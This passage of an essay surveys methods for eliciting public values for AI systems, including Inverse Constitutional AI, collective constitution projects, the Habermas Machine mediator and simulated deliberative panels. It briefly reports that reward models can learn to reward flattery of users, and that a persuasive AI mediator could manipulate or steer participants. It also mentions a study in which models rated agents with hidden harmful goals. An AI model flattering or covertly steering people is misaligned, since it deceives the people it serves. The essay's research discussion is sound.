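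A developer could train a model to earn high scores, but Hitzig and colleagues present the rubrics as a way to examine models and warn that a higher score isn't always better. The rubrics have an advantage over an ordinary reward model because a reader can see what produced a score. For example, one criterion is that an AI should tell parents to express unconditional love. Anyone who disagrees can remove that line and recalculate the scores.

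### Working backwards from people's choices

Most comparison data doesn't include people's reasons for their choices, and some researchers try to infer them. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) call their method *Inverse Constitutional AI* because it derives a constitution from people's choices. A language model suggests principles that could explain why people chose one reply over another. The method groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group and tests how often each principle picks the reply that people picked. The principles that do this most often form a short constitution. The researchers judge it by how well a language model given the constitution can reproduce the original choices.

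Inferring principles from people's choices can reveal an unintended pattern, such as a taste for long answers, but it can't show why people chose as they did. Suppose that in 100 comparisons about parenting, "choose the reply that takes the child's feelings seriously" matches people's choice 70 times and "choose the longer reply" matches it 72 times. The second principle fits the data slightly better, but few parents would want it in a constitution. Someone still has to ask people which of the two they endorse.

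In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a finished reward model and convert it into a readable rubric. They point out that reward models trained on millions of human judgements can pick up accidents of labelling and unintended biases, including a preference for flattery. A developer would probably notice and delete a rubric line that rewarded praise for the user, but the same preference is much harder to spot in a reward model's numbers.

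No method can infer a value from people's choices if they had no way to express it by choosing between the replies they were shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the replies of 21 language models, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the replies did. Several replies drawn from the same model therefore tend to express the same outlook.

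Their remedy is to generate the replies together and prompt the model to make them reflect different values. They used this approach to collect the *Community Alignment* dataset, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. OpenAI's study similarly included replies that represented different opinions. Such data gives a reward model a better chance of learning how people differ, but the model will still average those differences if a developer fits one score to all of it.

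### What each route keeps and loses

The two public projects lose information at opposite ends, and their staff make different kinds of decision.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment study |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | General statements, some of which they write themselves | Four replies to a particular prompt |
| What this adds | Rules that anyone can read, including some the developer hadn't thought of | A fixed situation, and reasons for each choice |
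| What this loses | What a rule would do to an actual reply | Which general rule, if any, the person would support |
| How answers are combined | By a published formula, after moderation | By a reasoning model or a researcher looking for patterns |
| What happens to disagreement | Statements that one group rejects drop out | The study concentrates on preferences that most people share |
| Who decides afterwards | Researchers set the cut-off and the wording; the model resolves conflicts between principles | OpenAI's reviewers accept, postpone or refuse each proposal |

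Participants in the Anthropic project had more control over the text because the researchers chose a formula and largely accepted its results, but the text shaped an experimental model. OpenAI's participants advised on the document that guides its commercial products, and the company could reject their advice.

Both teams recognise that they didn't ask participants to judge how a principle or change would affect the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest giving participants examples of a model's behaviour to show what an abstract principle leads to. OpenAI writes that to find out whether people support a change, it would have to ask them about the change itself and its effects. A developer could draft a principle, train or prompt a model to follow it, and show people the model's replies before they vote. Voters who saw the model refuse to write the horror story might have limited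 their principle to users who haven't asked for one.

### What developers do with public input now

Anthropic has adopted at least one result from its Collective Constitutional AI experiment. According to the Claude 3 model card (2024), the company added a principle from this research that encourages respect for disability rights. The announcement of the much longer constitution of January 2026 mentions feedback from earlier versions of Claude and from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, but it does not mention a public vote or survey. Experts can raise objections that a brief vote would miss, but consulting them is different from asking the people who will use the system.

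OpenAI describes public input as one source of changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a version from before the August 2025 study, reports that pilots with around 1,000 people had already informed some changes, though they didn't yet reflect a broad range of views. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that many changes since the first version had come from public feedback, through online forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs". It also attributed changes to problems that staff find during testing, new safety policies, and new capabilities and products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

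That account doesn't identify which later changes came from the public, so an outsider can't compare the influence of 1,000 survey participants with that of a product team. Their influence is also hard to judge from outcomes alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had decided to allow erotic content for adults, less than two months after postponing the proposal. The decision matched what participants had wanted, but it could equally have come from commercial plans already under way. If OpenAI recorded the source of each change beside the text, participants could check what happened to their answers.

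## Can language models mediate between people or answer for them?

The people who voted on principles for Anthropic's experiment, or ranked replies for OpenAI, did not have to agree on wording. Researchers and software chose it afterwards. A language model could instead draft the wording while participants can still object to it. It could also predict their answers to questions nobody has asked them. Prediction needs much stronger evidence than drafting, because participants can reject a bad draft but may never see a bad prediction made on their behalf.

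### Drafting a statement for a group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to write statements that people with different opinions would endorse. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla drafted 16 statements from their opinions. A reward model then used each member's written opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree with each draft, so the same draft could score high for one member and low for another.

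Software combined these predictions using a formula from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $u_i$ is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the people with the lowest predicted agreement. If α is 0, the formula gives the plain average. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest predicted agreement in the group.

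Suppose three parents discuss how an AI should answer the message about the disobedient children. The reward model predicts agreement of 7, 7 and 1 with "The AI should recommend a talk", and 5, 5 and 4 with "The AI should ask how old the children are, then offer both approaches." With α at 0, the first statement wins by 5 to 4.67. With α at 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the second wins by 4.64 to 3.66. Someone therefore has to decide how much one person's strong objection counts. In the experiments, however, changing α did not reliably change the average rating or the lowest one.

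The project involved 3,211 people. Groups preferred the trained model's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that had only been prompted more than 70 per cent of the time. Participants also preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time, though members had not written those opinions to win agreement. On questions that had divided the group, at least one statement won some agreement from every member in 40.8 per cent of rounds.

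The statements reflected the particular group's opinions. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale. Still, Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred the model's statements.

An example they drew at random suggests one possible reason. One participant wanted lower speed limits to cut pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits in some built-up areas, and a third thought the current limits were mainly fine. The model wrote that current limits are appropriate, although two of the three had asked for lower ones somewhere, and it called for stricter enforcement and more education about fast driving. Those measures are easier to agree on than the limits, which were the subject of the question.

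### The Habermas Machine

A larger project followed, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion.
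2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and software treats the predictions as votes in an election.
4. The members rank the drafts that did best, and their real votes pick a winner.
5. Each member privately criticises the winner, and the machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements.
6. The members vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

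Using rankings avoids assuming that one person's rating of 7 means the same as another's. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine received criticisms to work with, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator.

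Another 155 people, acting as outside judges, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. According to the paper's summary, they also rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. But the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

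Revising the statements in response to criticisms made them more popular. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might favour a text they have worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher. The revised statements also gave the minority a weight of 36 per cent, more than its average 29 per cent share of the group.

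Participants' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a split of four to one scores 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such change in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

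Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement. But participants also seemed to move closer together when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the increase in agreement may come from mediation in general.

In April and May 2023, the researchers tried the machine on 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The participants met online in groups for three weekly sessions, without experts or a briefing, and every group discussed the same nine questions. The table shows some of the changes.

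| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum, and Tessler and colleagues call the other three shifts more marginal.

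A system trained to maximise endorsement may learn to word statements vaguely, which is a drawback for a developer who needs principles for a constitution. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may also endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if they do not fully share the view it expresses.

### Could the mediator be steering people?

A mediator that changes people's minds may be helping them understand each other or persuading them. The groups whose members read only one another's opinions did not move closer together. Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence that mediation works, but it also shows that the machine's text affected people differently from what other participants wrote.

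The risk that a mediating model will sway participants has grown since these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, including debate champions. Bakker and colleagues had already warned that a system able to persuade could learn to present arguments manipulatively. Even a mediator with no political aim may move groups toward one side if it gives better reasons for that side because its training text contained them. The developer would then record the result as what people value.

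Tessler and colleagues reply that they found no sign of such an effect. They measured how far each statement agreed or disagreed with a proposal and compared this with the middle opinion in the group. Groups whose statements leaned further towards agreement were not significantly more likely to move that way. This makes crude steering less likely, but a statement exactly in the middle can still include the best argument for one side and a weak one for the other.

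A stronger test would randomly assign groups to mediators built by different companies and compare the groups' final opinions. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, so it may turn a group's shared mistake into a clear and popular statement.

### Recording people so that a model can imitate them

Even a fast mediator needs people to write opinions and vote. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (March 2023), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a way to answer questions when nobody has time to convene a group. He argued that a democratic process could write a constitution but couldn't judge every reply used to train a model. A reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot gets millions of questions about values.

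The plan starts by collecting such questions, including controversial topics and borderline cases under a company's content policy. People from varied backgrounds then deliberate about them. AI assistants gather facts, set out opposing arguments and suggest compromises, so the participants can concentrate on what matters to them. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. Leike prefers this to recording age or income, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

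Developers would next train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background. For a new question, they would run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that lets a user object. Pressing it would start a simulated panel debate on whether the reply was appropriate, which the user could read or join. If the panel rejected the reply, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used for training.

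The result would depend heavily on how the panel's conclusions are combined. A simple vote tends to neglect minorities with strong views, so Leike also considers quadratic voting, in which people can cast more votes on the issues they care about most, but each extra vote on an issue uses more voting credits than the last. A developer could prevent simulated voters from secretly trading votes, as real voters could. Running the same question under several voting methods and with different panels would show how much the answer depends on each.

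### When would the imitation count as people's judgement?

Leike suggests three ways to measure how faithful the imitation is. The first is the standard measure of prediction error during training, which is not very informative because it mostly tracks the choice of particular phrases. Participants could also rate how well the model represents their values and the way they deliberate. The best but most expensive test is to compare the simulated panel's decisions with a real panel's.

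A model that answers for people must match their decisions, but a high match rate can mislead. If real panels approve 80 of 100 replies, a model that approves everything matches them 80 per cent of the time. Matching totals can mislead too. If 60 of 100 panellists favour the talk over the rules, a model that assigns 60 votes for the talk at random gets the total exactly right, but only about 52 of the individual votes. A developer who wants to claim that the model can answer for particular people has to compare its answers with each person's, on questions that were not in its training data.

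The model would also have to change its answers when the people it represents would change theirs. Clara, for example, opposed alerts to the child-protection authorities because few were correct, but would want them back if most were. A model that had learned only that Clara opposes alerts would wrongly predict that she still opposed them. Leike lists simulating such changes among the technical difficulties. He adds that making simulated people better informed may change their values, because education changes real people's values.

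Perfect agreement is too much to ask, since people don't always agree with themselves, as the kidney experiments showed. A fairer test would be to put the same questions to two similar human panels and see whether the model matches each panel about as well as the panels match each other.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to assume that current models would pass. In *EVALUESTEER*, even the best model became much less accurate when a user's profile mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, as a page or two of life history would. The *CoVal* scores were not imitations of particular people, but they matched a crowd's ranking more often than an individual's choices, which suggests that a crowd is easier to predict than its members.

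Simulated panellists may also be too alike, since models' replies varied much less than people's preferences in the research behind the *Community Alignment* dataset.

### Groups of models that became more accurate

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, September 2026) reports encouraging results for discussion between models, at least on questions with known answers. The study used small, cheap models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. Three of them then exchanged short messages in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. In the first three of the four tasks below, each model then answered again alone.

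| Task | What counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Estimate the number of discs in a jar, from 14 photographs | The actual number |
| Judge whether 100 conference papers deserved acceptance | The human reviewers' verdict |
| Rate how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was, in 50 records | Whether the agent had a hidden harmful goal |
| Forecast group winners and knockout matches at the 2026 World Cup | The results |

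In all four tasks, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' independent answers, though the improvement could be modest. For the jar, the average of three models' independent estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and their agreed estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Models that saw one another's estimates without talking improved less.

Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. This is a concern for Leike's plan, which relies on copies of one model with different written backgrounds. Those backgrounds might supply enough variety, but a developer would have to test that.

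The models also rarely departed from the group's decision. For 82 of the 100 papers, their private answers afterwards matched the agreed score exactly. Some of the people who discussed moral dilemmas abandoned the group's verdict in private. If models seldom do this, a private final answer is a poor check on whether a simulated group has merely conformed.

These results don't show that simulated groups give the right answers about values. Discussion improves an estimate of the number of discs by removing errors, and anyone can confirm the improvement by counting them. Suppose three models are asked about the disobedient children. Two choose the talk and one chooses the rules, but after a discussion all three choose the talk. The change may have corrected a mistake, or it may have removed a view that millions of parents hold. The conversation could look the same in both cases, and there is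 no count to check the answer against.

Assessing the conference papers comes closest to answering a value question, because merit is partly a matter of judgement. But the researchers scored the models against the reviewers' verdict. If reviewers favour fashionable topics, a group of models that shares this bias will score better than one that doesn't. To score answers about parenting this way, a developer would first have to choose whose verdict counts as correct, which is part of what elicitation is supposed to settle. Scoring against a real panel's verdict would measure how well the models imitate the panel, but not whether the panel was right.

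### Does it matter who gave the answer?

Some philosophers would object to replacing people with a simulated panel even if it always reached the decision those people would have reached. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, as well as for the decisions they produce, and that automating them destroys that value. When people disagree deeply and have unequal power, they also need a fair and transparent procedure to settle their differences, and a model's prediction cannot replace one. They would therefore keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, but are more hopeful about using them in public debate outside government, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

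The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* makes the related complaint that modern politics is a system for producing decisions rather than citizens. On this view, a parent who spends a weekend arguing about how an AI should treat families gains something that a simulation of that parent can't provide. The objection applies less to the Habermas Machine, whose participants still write, criticise and vote. But they never speak to one another, and Tessler and colleagues accept that the method may lose body language and the chance to form relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the machine in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

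Leike agrees that people should take part in important decisions, and offers simulation as a cheap approximation for other decisions. He thinks the realistic alternative for those is that a technology company's staff decide alone, or that the most profitable answer is chosen. A company could publish simulated debates so that anyone could check whether their view had been considered, or add their own background and run the panel again. He concedes that most people would never take part, that the system would rely on technology few of them understand, and that there would be nobody to blame when a decision went wrong.

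Tessler and colleagues make a more limited defence of the Habermas Machine, as one part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants and safeguards such as expert testimony. The institutions running the process would be responsible for providing these, but Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such tools well.

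An AI company that presents a simulated panel as its best guess at what informed people would want needs evidence that the guess is accurate. Accuracy isn't enough to support a claim that the public chose the rule, because no member of the public chose it. A company that trains on both simulated and human answers should label the simulated ones, or a later team may mistake them for votes.

Developers could also use simulated panels to choose questions for real people, which doesn't depend on the simulated people having any authority. A developer could run the panels on thousands of questions, pick those on which they divide most sharply, and pay real people to deliberate about them. It should add a random sample of the remaining questions, in case the models agree on something that divides people.
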